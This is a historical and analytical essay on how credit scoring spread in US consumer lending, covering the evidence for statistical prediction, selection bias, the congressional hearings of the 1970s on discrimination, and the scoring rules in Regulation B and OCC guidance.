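Poon finds that the industry took more than twenty years to see scoring as an integral part of lending. The credit managers in Lauer's history had learned to read character from interviews, and Fair Isaac was offering to replace that skill with adding up points. Branch staff had little patience with strangers who went through their files. Durand had expected lenders to trust their own judgment, and he thought this was reasonable because he had tentatively concluded that the firms in his study had already chosen their borrowers so carefully that stricter selection would hardly be profitable.

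Poon's reading of trade journals suggests that managers worried mainly about the expense of handling many small loans, while Fair Isaac was offering to reduce defaults. The company found ways to address both concerns. It designed some scorecards so that lenders could approve an applicant who scored high enough on the application form alone, without buying a credit report for two or three dollars. A senior Fair Isaac analyst told Poon that the savings sometimes covered the cost of developing the scorecard.

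Rosenberger said that scoring eventually won "simply because it worked". Poon objects that a method cannot spread because of results nobody has seen yet, and that Fair Isaac had to persuade lenders to try scoring and adapt it before there were any results to see. This is a fair point about the 1960s, but it leaves open whether scorecards predicted better than the managers.

### The case for statistical prediction

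The best evidence for scores came from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the forecasts of trained professionals with those of a statistical rule. The predicted outcomes included success in training, reoffending after prison and recovery from mental illness. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the professionals.

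Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, helped explain why in 1979 by showing that even crude formulas that weighted every factor equally often beat expert judges. Experts usually know which facts matter, but they combine them inconsistently from one case to the next. This implies that much of a scorecard's advantage in lending could come from applying the same points every time, whatever the exact points are. It also weakens the claim that scorecards do better because of sophisticated statistics.

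Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, describes two later reviews of research comparing statistical methods with human judgment. In 1989 Dawes and two colleagues reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that a properly developed statistical method is likely to do at least as well as the professional, even when the professional has more information. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies. The statistical rule did better in up to half of them and the human judges in up to one in seven, depending on how large a difference counts, and the rest were roughly tied. Only five of the 136 studies dealt with economic matters. The rule did better in four of those, but by more than a slight margin in only two.

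In lending, a rule should have an advantage over a loan officer's judgment. An officer sees many similar cases but may wait months or years to learn how each one turned out, and a boss is more likely to ask about the approved loans that failed than about the good customers who were sent away. The alternative to a score was often a list of requirements, and failing any one of them could mean rejection. Fishelson-Holstine (2004) points out in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* that under such a list no strength can make up for a weakness. A requirement to own a home would exclude the renter who scored 94 on the invented scorecard above, although that renter is a much better risk than the homeowner who scored 60.

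Fishelson-Holstine also gives the figures most favorable to scoring. She writes that in Fair Isaac's first projects, scorecards cut delinquencies by up to 20 to 30% at a similar volume of lending, or allowed lenders to make 20 to 30% more loans at the same delinquency rate. She was Fair Isaac's vice president of research and development, so these figures come from the company that sold the scorecards. The savings in time and money have better support. The Federal Reserve reported to Congress in 2007 that scores based on credit records had substantially reduced the cost and time of credit decisions.

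### Scorecards against loan officers

Lenders had little direct evidence that a scorecard would beat their own staff. The obvious test was a controlled comparison of both methods on the same applicants, but Chandler and Coffman admitted in 1979 that nobody had reported one. Their article is nonetheless often cited as proof that scores are more accurate. Rona-Tas found that most of the evidence came from Fair Isaac itself.

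The independent evidence came mainly from studies of overrides, in which a loan officer approved an applicant whom the scorecard had rejected. These loans tended to turn out badly, but Rona-Tas objects that the studies used the wrong comparison. In the invented example, a scorecard predicts that 11% of people with a score of 60 will default. If officers approve some of them and only 8% default, the officers have picked better risks than the score could. Yet 8% would still look bad beside an average of, say, 4% for all approved loans, because most of those went to people with much higher scores. A fairer test would compare the overrides with loans just above the cut-off. The studies also ignored cases in which an officer refused someone whom the scorecard would have accepted. Nobody can check those decisions, because the applicant never got the loan.

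The choice of statistical method also matters. Rona-Tas ran three common methods on the same British data. All three classified the borrower correctly in only half of the cases, and in another 38% some methods were right and others wrong. Linear and logistic regression had the same overall accuracy but misclassified different people. A lender could switch between them without noticing any change in its losses, while some applicants would go from approved to refused.

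*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler, Snitkof and colleagues, 2024) tests whether automation changes who gets served, using the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial animus. After traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. This is good evidence that taking people out of the process can reduce unequal treatment. But the lenders decided which firms to serve without carrying any credit risk, so the study cannot show whether machines predict default better than loan officers.

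### The applicants nobody observed

All of these comparisons share a limitation that Durand noticed in 1941. A lender learns how people repay only if it lends to them, so its files don't show how the people it refused would have repaid. The resulting distortion is called *selection bias*. Durand suspected it in his own results on income. His samples contained no paupers or unemployed people, because lenders had already turned them away, so they could not show how much a seriously inadequate income matters. He explained that a low efficiency index meant only that putting more emphasis on a factor would not help, not that lenders could safely put less emphasis on it.

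Willis estimated what would happen if the bank replaced its officers' decisions with a cut-off score of 170, supposing that the officers had been refusing 42% of applicants. The last column below shows how much the missing results could change that estimate. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that everyone the officers refused but the scorecard accepted would default.

| Share of all applicants | Officers | Scorecard, Willis's projection | Scorecard, worst case |
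|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and good | 49% | 66% | 44% |
| Approved and bad | 9% | 7% | 29% |
| Refused | 42% | 27% | 27% |

Among borrowers whose repayment the bank had seen, the scorecard would have accepted fewer good ones than the officers did, 44% of applicants instead of 49%. The projected gain comes entirely from a further 24% whom the officers had refused. Willis assumed that refused applicants would pass the cut-off at the same rate as known bad borrowers, but that about 90% of those who passed would repay, like the approved borrowers above the cut-off. The true figure is probably between the last two columns, but the bank's files cannot show where. The same problem affects any claim that a scorecard increases lending at no extra risk, unless the lender has made the additional loans and waited to see whether they were repaid.

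Earl Isaac's test at Household Finance, a consumer lender, had a similar weakness, because it could cover only people who had received loans. He compared scorecards with and without race, and they agreed. This suggested that a lender could leave race out without losing accuracy and would not misjudge Black borrowers by doing so.

An invented example shows what such a test can miss. One hundred people in group A and one hundred in group B apply without a bank account. Loan officers approve only the 20 in each group who have a letter from a long-standing employer, and 2 of each 20 default. Suppose 28 of the 80 people refused in group A would have defaulted, but only 8 of the 80 refused in group B, because banks had avoided group B's neighborhood and many reliable people there had no account. The risk of default among all these applicants is then 30% in group A and 10% in group B. But the lender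 has repayment data only for the people it approved, so scorecards with and without group membership would both put the risk at 10% for each group, and both would be wrong about group A.

Adding race may also have changed little because occupation or housing already carried much of the same information. Nor does the result show how many people of each race a scorecard turns away. Isaac's test was therefore evidence that race added little to the prediction for Household's existing borrowers, but not that scoring was neutral toward everyone who applied.

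Developers have tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring* (Kiefer and Larson, 2004) defines as methods that use refused applicants' characteristics in place of repayment data. Willis mentions the crude option of counting every refused applicant as bad, which builds the loan officers' past mistakes into the new scorecard. He prefers to use the first scorecard to label each refused applicant as good or bad, add them to the sample and recalculate the points. In his experience this changes the results only slightly, as one would expect, since the labels come from the scorecard that the developer is trying to correct.

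Only actual loans can supply the missing results. A lender could approve everyone for a while, or a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and see who repays. Rona-Tas points out that this is expensive and that different people would apply if they knew that nobody was checking. Quietly approving a small random share would weaken the second objection, but the lender would still lose money on defaults. Without such loans, lenders have less evidence for judging groups they have often refused. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, find that lenders in the United States are more uncertain about the default risk of historically underserved groups.

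## What Congress was told about scoring, 1972 to 1979

In the 1970s lenders had little direct evidence that a scorecard chose borrowers better than a loan officer did. They still told Congress repeatedly that scoring was objective, because Congress was deciding which facts a lender could hold against an applicant. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 already prohibited discrimination by race, religion and national origin in mortgage lending. But mortgage lenders did not use scores until the mid-1990s, so whether such a law should apply to a formula first became a question for store accounts, credit cards and personal loans.

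### The 1972 commission

In 1968 Congress created the National Commission on Consumer Finance to study consumer lending, with three members appointed by the president, three senators and three representatives. The discrimination chapter of its report, *Consumer Credit in the United States* (1972), describes credit as "a privilege for the deserving" that lenders should never refuse "solely because of characteristics such as race, creed, color, occupation, or sex".

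The commission's staff defended scoring by comparing it to car insurance. In one midwestern city, a one-car family paid $196 for insurance if it had a 16-year-old son and $110 if it had a 16-year-old daughter. Many careful young men overpay under this system, but the staff argued that with a single price, a much larger proportion of young women would overpay. Sorting drivers into ever smaller groups would cost too much, and lenders had the same problem. Nobody proposed to stop one finance company from using a scoring sheet that gave 15 points to applicants with 8 to 14 years in the same job, gave 3 points to those with 1 to 5 years, and counted fourteen other factors.

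Years in a job and sex both divide people into groups with different records, and the insurance comparison gives no reason to let a lender use one and not the other. The staff relied on competition to deal with prejudice. If a lender turned away good customers because of some "archaic rule of thumb", rivals would take them, and a good scoring system would help the rivals find them. The recommendations on discrimination therefore included no federal ban, but they did include a request that the states change laws that made lenders wary of married women. Such competition would protect people who are better risks than lenders believe, but not someone whose group does default more often, since every competitor's scorecard would contain the same information.

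The commission supported scoring but, according to Poon, opposed any law requiring lenders to use scores, because small lenders could not afford them. It had also paid for a study by Ronda Paul of Purdue University, who could not build a scoring system that predicted whether low-income borrowers would repay. Paul concluded that the questions on the usual application form were informative about richer people, and suggested asking about things like church membership and magazine subscriptions instead.

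Five of the six members from Congress attached statements disagreeing with parts of the report. Representative Henry Gonzalez objected that many findings were "actually those of the staff rather than the Commission itself". Senator William Proxmire complained that the staff had drawn policy from econometrics. The foreword confirms that the staff prepared the findings and that members disagreed with some of them. The chairman's covering letter mentions a controversy over interest rate ceilings, and the dissents were not aimed at scoring in particular. But they make the report's praise of scoring better evidence of what a group of economists thought in 1972 than of what Congress thought.

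### The demand for individual judgment

The commission's hearings in May 1972 produced much of the early evidence about women. One witness said that after her wedding she wrote to the stores where she had accounts to give them her new name and address. One store closed her account at once, and all of them sent her forms asking about her husband's job and bank.

In a test by St. Paul's Department of Human Rights, a man and a woman with nearly identical qualifications each asked banks for $600 to buy a used car. Each was the family's earner and had a spouse in school. Eleven of the 23 banks surveyed told the woman they required or preferred her husband's signature. The man then visited those eleven and two others that had made her no commitment. Only one of the thirteen insisted on his wife's signature, and six offered him the loan without it. This was strong evidence against loan officers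 and bank policies, but it showed little about scorecards.

The House Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs (1974) considered two bills, one covering race, color, religion, national origin, age, sex and marital status, and the other covering only sex and marital status. Congress passed the narrower version that year as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who presided, explained that it would make lenders assess creditworthiness by treating applicants as individuals, "not as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". Taken literally, this would have outlawed scoring, since a scorecard consists of such statistics.

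Congress held further hearings in April and July 1975 on extending the Act. The US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, took a position close to Sullivan's. It recommended that lenders assess every application individually and use no "actuarial or statistical findings", but also that they apply objective criteria consistently. Poon points out that the second recommendation helped scoring, which the first had rejected, because a scorecard applies the same criteria to every application.

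John Martin, who spoke for two associations of retired people, showed senators letters in which banks refused or withdrew credit at a fixed age. Continental Illinois National Bank reserved one kind of account for people under 63. A Mr. Brown of New Jersey was invited to apply for a MasterCharge card, then turned down because he was retired. He had more than $14,000 in retirement income, $50,000 in securities and an apartment with no mortgage, and his only debt was $50 to Texaco. Some card issuers gave customers free life insurance to cover their balances, but the insurers would not accept anyone over 65. Martin asked that lenders judge a first-time applicant in his seventies by the same criteria as one in his twenties.

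Several bankers replied that a law was unnecessary because discrimination loses money. When Senator Joseph Biden asked an executive of National BankAmericard, now Visa, whether avoiding discrimination was just good business, he answered, "That's right." The deputy secretary of the Treasury accepted that premise but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if lenders had no sound reason to discriminate, a simple law against it would not restrict them much. Companies that used scorecards had a harder case to make, because they wanted to keep some group differences that did predict repayment.

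### Montgomery Ward's defense

The retailer Montgomery Ward sold $3.62 billion of goods in 1974, about half of it on credit. It had signed its first contract with Fair Isaac in 1960, and by 1975 it used 26 scorecards for different parts of the country. Ward's assistant corporate credit manager explained the scorecards at both hearings in 1975. Fair Isaac did not testify, and no witness named it, but Poon finds that Fair Isaac supplied all of the industry's information about how scoring worked. Congress therefore heard the same account from several companies without learning that it came from one source.

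Ward's witness contrasted scoring with what the trade called blackballing, in which a single disapproved fact was enough to refuse an applicant. Ward's scorecards weighed about twelve facts, so "no single characteristic can be the sole determinant for credit denial". In a paper for the House committee, the company said it did not pick these facts by prejudice. A characteristic earned points only if it separated good accounts from bad ones, so sex would earn none if men held 60% of the good accounts and 60% of the bad ones. The company argued that any characteristic that did separate them should stay on the scorecard, even age or marital status.

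The witness also told senators that each applicant belonged to many groups at once, and that Ward's systems allowed about half a trillion combinations of answers. Numbers of this size are easy to reach, since twelve questions with eight possible answers each give 8¹², or about 69 billion, combinations. The number of combinations has no bearing on the complaint, because if a card gives women 10 points fewer than men, every woman scores 10 points lower than a man who gives the same answers to the other questions.

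Ward's paper had a better argument about checking decisions. It argued that fairness meant refusing people only after an accurate calculation based on relevant experience, and that a lender could verify the calculation against its records. Nobody can check a loan officer's impression of an applicant this way. But the records belonged to one lender, and Ward's witness said that the system did not measure creditworthiness "in the abstract". A senior vice president of Republic Bank of Dallas told the House committee he was surprised that the scorecard for his bank's credit card could not tell good from bad customers of another of its loan products. "Objective" in this testimony meant faithful to a particular set of past accounts. Ward did not promise equal results, and it claimed accuracy only for its own customers.

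### The word "solely"

The industry also tried to influence the wording of the law. In April 1975 the Interbank Card Association, which represented MasterCharge banks, asked that the ban on discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin apply only to decisions "based solely on those grounds". In July the American Bankers Association proposed similar wording for age, under which a bank could not refuse someone "solely" because of an arbitrary age limit.

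With "solely" in the law, a bank could no longer tell a customer that he was too old, but a scorecard could still subtract points for his age, because a score never depends on one fact alone. In an invented example involving race, a lender approves applicants with 100 points, and two applicants each have 95 before race is counted. One gets 7 points for being white and is approved with 102. The other gets none for being Black and is refused with 95. Race decided the outcome, yet the lender could truthfully say that it had not refused him solely because of race, since it would have approved a Black applicant with better answers to the other questions.

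Household Finance had scored applicants by race. Sheldon Feldman of the FTC described its scale of 7, 4 and 0 points, which also appears in Kiviat's history. He told legislators that of two people identical except for race, one would get credit and the other would not. Proxmire called it "shocking". Household's assistant vice president wrote to Biden that the guide was part of a test developed by an independent company. He said Household had used it briefly and dropped it voluntarily in 1970, before the Justice Department began investigating Household.

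Poon confirmed with Robert Sanderson, who had worked on the Household project, that the independent company was Fair Isaac. Sanderson said that race predicted repayment if a lender knew nothing else about a person, but added almost nothing once the lender had the person's other answers. Household agreed in a settlement with the government to stop considering race, but maintained that the United States had no authority over its lending outside real estate. Feldman cited this as a reason to extend the Act.

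### The 1976 amendments

President Ford signed the extension in March 1976. A White House memorandum in the Ford Library (1976) lists the additions as race, color, religion, national origin, age, receipt of public assistance and the exercise of rights under consumer credit law. None of the agencies it lists objected, though a governor of one of them, the Federal Reserve, had told the House in 1974 that the Fed seriously questioned whether specific rules could forbid subjective considerations.

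Congress left the word "solely" out of the ban, so a lender could not award points for race or sex even if the scorecard included other factors. The Federal Reserve had expected this even under the 1974 Act. One of its governors, Jeffrey Bucher, told the House in April 1975 that a scoring system that gave married people more points than unmarried ones was probably illegal. The amended Act makes an exception for age, which a statistically sound scoring system may consider as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

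Congress also refused the Civil Rights Commission's main request and let lenders go on using statistics about groups of borrowers. It left each lender to decide what made someone creditworthy, and it neither required nor prohibited scoring.

### ZIP codes and the charge of arbitrariness

The 1976 list did not address whether a lender could mark people down for where they lived. Lenders had long refused mortgages in whole neighborhoods, a practice called redlining, and critics now used the word for credit cards. *Credit card redlining* (1979) is the record of the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs' hearings on June 4 and 5, 1979, although Poon gives the year as 1978. The law required lenders to explain refusals, and Fair Isaac had designed standard codes for them to use. One of these codes gave such offense that it led to the bill under discussion, S. 15. The disclosure rules had thus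 shown applicants something about the formula that they would not otherwise have known.

Location had long been part of scoring. Companies often had separate scorecards for different regions, as American Investment had since the 1950s, and a ZIP code applied the same idea to a smaller area. Both helped statisticians separate good accounts from bad ones, but scoring by ZIP code meant that applicants could lose points because their neighbors did not pay their bills. A ZIP code can also be a proxy for race.

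Senator Paul Tsongas suggested separating acceptable from unacceptable facts by whether people can control them, as the sociologist Frederick Wherry recounts in The Emancipator. People can affect whether they pay their bills, but they cannot stop being Black, Greek or Hungarian. This test explains why years in a job seemed fairer than sex. It works less well for an address because, although people can move, someone who needs credit to do so, or whom landlords elsewhere turn away, has little control over a ZIP code.

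The complaints went well beyond location. *Computers, Credit, and Human Dignity* (Weinberg, 2024) describes a largely forgotten opposition to the scoring systems of the 1970s. Unlike today's bureau scores, which use only credit history and related financial information, those systems used facts such as how long a person had lived at the same address and whether he had a telephone. Their supporters regarded race and religion as legitimate data too. Critics charged that the systems reproduced bias, depended on spurious correlations and gave arbitrary results. They also thought that deciding credit this way took away people's control over their own lives and reinforced social hierarchy. Their most basic objection was that it was inconsistent with human dignity.

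The marketing scholar Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, compared the points that retailers gave for two characteristics and concluded that a system could be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. Both could be true because "arbitrary" had more than one meaning in these debates. To Ward it meant having no basis in the data. Some legislators also used it for a factor with no understandable connection to repayment. If people without telephones default more often, a lender that deducts points for having no telephone is not arbitrary in Ward's sense. But it may still be unable to tell the applicant what a telephone has to do with paying a debt, and more data will not provide that explanation.

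These critics did not win legislation to stop the use of such facts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still does not list location among the forbidden grounds. According to Weinberg, lenders had given up the older systems by the early 1990s for economic reasons, not because of public policy.

### William Fair against banned variables

Fair Isaac's co-founder William Fair testified at the 1979 hearings. He estimated that scoring systems helped decide 20 to 30% of the tens of millions of credit applications lenders handled each year. He said little about ZIP codes and instead opposed the whole policy of prohibiting lenders from using certain information. He warned that senators who took away variables might get results "directly contrary" to what they intended.

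Fair argued that a scorecard with less information makes more mistakes, so more borrowers default for the same number of loans. Some good risks are also refused credit while worse ones get it, which he considered unfair in itself. He said that if Congress wanted to help a group, it should set a target and let lenders meet it with the best formula available. He asked senators to "separate the social choices from the mechanism" that carries them out. If Congress told lenders to accept women at a rate 1% or 10% higher, he said, they would comply, and everyone could measure the result.

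In an invented example, a lender has 2,000 applicants and enough money for 1,000 loans. It knows whether each applicant has a bank account and which of two groups they belong to.

| Applicants | Number | Share who would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, bank account | 500 | 5% |
| Group A, no account | 500 | 8% |
| Group B, bank account | 500 | 10% |
| Group B, no account | 500 | 20% |

If the lender may consider both an applicant's group and whether the applicant has an account, it approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If the law forbids it to consider the group, it sees a default rate of 7.5% among people with accounts and 14% among the rest, and approves those with accounts. Fair's alternative would let it use both facts but require it to make, for instance, 100 loans to group B.

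| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts allowed | 1,000 | 0 | 65 |
| Group forbidden | 500 | 500 | 75 |
| Both facts allowed, target of 100 for group B | 900 | 100 | 67 |

Fair was right that the ban increases defaults, in this case by ten. He could also point to the 500 people in group A without bank accounts, who lose their loans to people who are slightly worse risks. With a target, Congress can see that every 100 loans it moves to group B add two defaults. The ban moves 500 loans without anyone having chosen that number. But Fair's critics feared the result in the first row, where the most accurate rule refuses all 500 people in group B with bank accounts, even though 450 of them would have repaid.

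Senator Carl Levin asked Fair whether the law should prevent lenders from using the predictive value of race. Fair had already said of the existing ban, "If it's the law of the land, one obeys the law." He answered that lenders should be able to use race if the purpose was to give credit to the creditworthy, as well as a faulty method could. "You feel that you should be allowed to consider race?" Levin asked. "That is correct," Fair replied. He gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin.

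Levin told Fair that society had decided not to stereotype people by race, religion or ethnic origin, "even though it has statistical value". Even if a computer showed that people from Yugoslavia paid faster or slower than people from Austria, he said, lenders could not use that information. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about women's pensions a year earlier in *Manhart*. Fair told the senators that it was "your prerogative, duty, and responsibility, not mine" to decide what was fair.

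The accuracy lost by banning a variable depends on how much it adds to the others. Fair's own company had evidence that weakened his case on race. Earl Isaac's test at Household had shown no gain from using it. The test was limited to existing borrowers, but Fair had no better evidence that banning race greatly reduced accuracy. His warning about unintended results was stronger for sex. Durand had found in 1941 that women were better risks than men. If that was still true, forbidding lenders to consider sex took away points that women would have earned.

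Fair's separation of social choices from the formula is harder to defend. Developers had already built their own choices into the formula, and some of the accounts they used came from years when lenders openly turned people away by race and sex. As Poon puts it, a scorecard copies the past it was built from, including its discrimination. Fair's plan would also have required lenders to go on recording race and using it against some applicants, which is what Levin and Tsongas objected to. But recording race would have made it easier to check how scores affected Black customers than it was under the ban. Ward, for example, no longer asked applicants about race, so it had no simple way to find out.

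### How the law helped scoring anyway

Seven weeks after the hearings, on July 24, 1979, the Federal Reserve Board's *Staff paper on issues involved in the Boards request for public comment* (1979) set out questions about how the anti-discrimination rules in Regulation B should apply to scoring. By then the law had given many lenders a new reason to buy scorecards. They were answerable for treating applicants consistently, and using a formula that left out the facts the law prohibited was an easy way to show that they did. Sanderson told Poon that the Act "turned out to be a real benefit to Fair Isaac", because it pushed lenders who had never accepted scoring to adopt it.

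The sociologist Donncha Marron has argued that the state gave scoring official approval to guarantee equal opportunity. Poon replies that Congress never judged scoring to be fairer than other methods, and that lenders adopted it because it made compliance easier to demonstrate. The hearings mostly support Poon, since legislators rejected nearly everything that scorecard users asked for. But the rule on age partly supports Marron, because Congress let lenders with a statistically sound system award points by age, which other lenders could not do.

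Fair Isaac eventually adopted the position it had opposed. Around 2003, the company told consumers in a pamphlet that FICO scores gave lenders a "fair and objective" evaluation and did not consider race, sex, religion, nationality or marital status. In 1979 its founder had told senators that leaving out such facts would make credit decisions less fair.

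## What Regulation B required of a scoring system

The amended Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed a lender to award points for age only if its scoring system was "demonstrably and statistically sound". Congress left the Federal Reserve to define the phrase, which it did in Regulation B. Lenders had to meet the definition only if they wanted to award points for age, although it resembles a certificate of quality.

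### Four conditions

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) sets four conditions for an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system:

- *Sample*: the developer must compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from "a reasonable preceding period of time".
- *Purpose*: the system must evaluate creditworthiness for the "legitimate business interests of the creditor", such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs.
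- *Method*: the developer must build and validate the system with "accepted statistical principles and methodology".
- *Revalidation*: the lender must test the system again from time to time and adjust it to keep its predictive ability.

These conditions exclude a table of points that a manager made up, or one that a lender built twenty years ago and never checked. But they set no minimum accuracy, so a scorecard that barely separated good accounts from bad ones could qualify if its developer had followed accepted methods. A lender does not have to show that its system beats its loan officers, or look at how the system affects different groups. The sample condition also calls for data that no lender fully has, since lenders can only guess which of the people they refused were creditworthy.

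A lender may buy a system, or build one from other lenders' records, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that test, it is no longer statistically sound "for that creditor". The same scorecard can therefore be statistically sound at one bank and judgmental at another. Ward's witness made a similar point to senators in 1975, saying that the company's scorecards did not measure creditworthiness in the abstract.

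The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.2*, sets no interval for retesting. It suggests checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores, or whether recent applicants still resemble the original sample. A system can pass such a test and still cost the lender more than before. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives an example in its guidance *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). A score of 200 on one scorecard once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30, so accounts with that score go bad about twice as often. The OCC still regards the scorecard as valid because people with higher scores still repay more often, and it ranks applicants as well as it did before.

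### The age rule

Under the commentary, a lender needs to meet the definition only if its system scores age. *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* (2004), published on the bankers' compliance website BankersOnline, repeated the point for a reader who had asked about the underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Most such software did not consider age, so it did not have to meet the definition.

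Any system that falls short of the definition counts as judgmental, and it remains lawful as long as it complies with the rest of Regulation B. A system whose points the lender set by guesswork would count as judgmental even if a computer added them up without error.

Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or older. The table below is a made-up example of what a lender with a statistically sound system could do if its records supported the points in the middle column.

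| Age | Points the records support | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 54 | 20 | 20 |
| 55 to 61 | 8 | 8 |
| 62 and over | 12 | 20 or more |

Elderly applicants must get at least as many points as the most favored younger group, whatever the records show. If the records had supported 26 points for them, the lender would have to give 26, because it may not score them lower than its experience warrants. One odd result is that an applicant gains 12 points on her sixty-second birthday. The exception mostly hurts young applicants, because a statistically sound system can give them fewer points for their age alone.

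A lender with a judgmental system may not count age itself against an applicant of any age. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* gives the example of a 60-year-old, whom such a lender cannot refuse because of his age. The lender may use age only to interpret some other fact about the applicant. For example, a short work history means less if the applicant has just entered the job market, and an elderly borrower may not live to repay a 30-year mortgage with a small down payment. Both kinds of system may favor people over 62, but neither may score race, sex or any other forbidden characteristic.

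A lender can also take account of age without awarding points for it, by using one scorecard for people in their twenties and another for everyone older. The regulation does not treat this as scoring age, because the second scorecard covers such a wide range of ages. A lender that puts elderly applicants into a narrower group is scoring age, and must make sure the system does not put them at a disadvantage. The OCC told banks it would look closely at any system with more than two age groups.

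In a few places Regulation B kept Representative Sullivan's idea that lenders should judge people as individuals. A lender may not use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children. If it considers how reliable a pension, alimony or part-time wages are, it must look at the applicant's own circumstances, not group averages. It may count whether the applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the listing is in the applicant's name, a rule that helped married women whose telephones were listed under their husbands' names. For most other facts, lenders could go on relying on group statistics.

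### Scoring as legal protection

These rules did not require lenders to use scores, but the trade press soon presented scores as a necessity. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine *Banking* told readers that credit judgments are discriminatory by nature, and that a bank "must be ready to prove they are not unfairly discriminatory". As Poon recounts, the editors advised any bank that made a significant volume of consumer loans without scores to start using them "fast, and well". The lawyer Roland Brandel was more cautious in the article they were introducing. He thought that subjective methods and unscientific scorecards both invited costly lawsuits, and that even well-made scorecards were "not problem free".

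Scorecards offered lenders protection because of how people prove disparate treatment. A woman who says a bank refused her a loan because of her sex will usually point to a man with similar qualifications who got one. If a loan officer made both decisions, the case depends on what the officer noticed, remembered and wrote down. If the bank used a scorecard, it can produce the table of points it applied to both applicants, which has no entry for sex.

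Scoring also left records. New York passed its own law against credit discrimination in 1974, which let lenders collect data to show that they were complying. A lender that had built a scorecard already had much of what it needed to do so. BankersOnline's *What's The Score On Credit Scoring*, a 1996 article advising banks, pointed out that developing a system means testing how well each factor predicts repayment, so that if anyone challenges a factor, "you have already prepared your defense".

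The OCC adopted this reasoning in a bulletin issued on May 20, 1997. Under its guidance, if a bank relies on scores alone, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated", so the bank can approve one and refuse the other without disparate treatment. Poon gives the bulletin's number as 97-42, but it is 1997-24 (OCC 1997).

Suppose a bank approves applicants with 200 points or more, and a white applicant scores 202 while a Black applicant scores 198. Their incomes, debts and jobs might look alike to someone reading both files. Before lenders used scoring, a bank examiner might have asked why only one got the loan. Under the bulletin, the four-point difference is a sufficient explanation. This reasoning is partly circular, because the score under suspicion is also used to judge which applicants are alike. It holds only to the extent that four points reflect a real difference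 in risk, and a single bank may not have enough bad loans to establish that.

According to the bulletin, disparate treatment could still occur with credit scoring if staff described an applicant's credit record subjectively before entering it, helped some applicants improve their applications and not others, or overrode the score. It told examiners to concentrate on overrides. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* reported that the agency worried loan officers who ignored "objective findings" might accidentally break fair lending rules.

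The OCC also promised not to look further into a variable that was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection to the applicant's creditworthiness. Some legislators in the 1970s had seen no such connection when scorecards took points off for having no telephone. But a bank could expect close scrutiny if it replaced a variable that a scorecard vendor had found predictive, or changed the weights in a vendor's sound system. When one bank planned to use Fair Isaac's system for internet loans and its old judgmental system for other applications, the OCC did not object, but it warned in a letter that the bank would inevitably treat some similar borrowers differently.

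Together these rules favored a single formula that the bank bought from a specialist, applied to everyone and left alone. They also discouraged exceptions that would have helped people. The 1996 advice told banks never to make a practice of overriding the system to approve loans to the groups they were trying to reach, because doing so would invalidate the system. The same article conceded that scoring was rigid and noted that an in-store system had turned down a governor of the Federal Reserve. A loan officer who was good at spotting reliable people below the cut-off, as some of the officers in Rona-Tas's argument might have been, became a legal risk for the bank.

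The bulletin came more than twenty years after *Banking*'s advice and applied only to national banks, so it cannot explain why lenders first adopted scoring. The agency still had doubts in September 2001, when Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001) reported that examiners were finding more and more fundamentally flawed models in their fair lending reviews. The agency rescinded the bulletin on April 17, 2026. The replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

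The official commentary on Regulation B goes further than the Act did, saying that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. It credits them with following rules and ignoring who the applicant is, but does not claim that they are accurate or produce equal results. The older commentary, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sample Notification Forms* (2014), ended the same paragraph with a warning that people could still challenge neutral factors under the effects test. The current text, which follows the July 2026 amendment, omits that warning but keeps the statement about objectivity.

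### The historians' dispute

Scholars disagree about how much the law contributed to scoring's spread and reputation. The OCC's bulletin and the commentary's use of the word "objectively" support Marron's view that the state approved scoring. The definition of a statistically sound system supports that view less than the term suggests, because the definition matters only for age. Poon objects that Marron relied mainly on the final texts of the Act and the regulation rather than the hearings behind them.

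The economists Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Durkin gave most of the credit to competition. In a 1989 monograph they called the Act a "monument to principles", since profit-seeking lenders had reason to replace unwarranted discrimination with statistical tools anyway. Poon replies that many lenders could not afford scorecards, and that the law turned the price of a scorecard from an obstacle into a necessary business expense. Her argument is convincing for the hesitant lenders of the 1970s but less so for the 1990s, when a lender could buy a ready-made score from a credit bureau instead of commissioning a scorecard.

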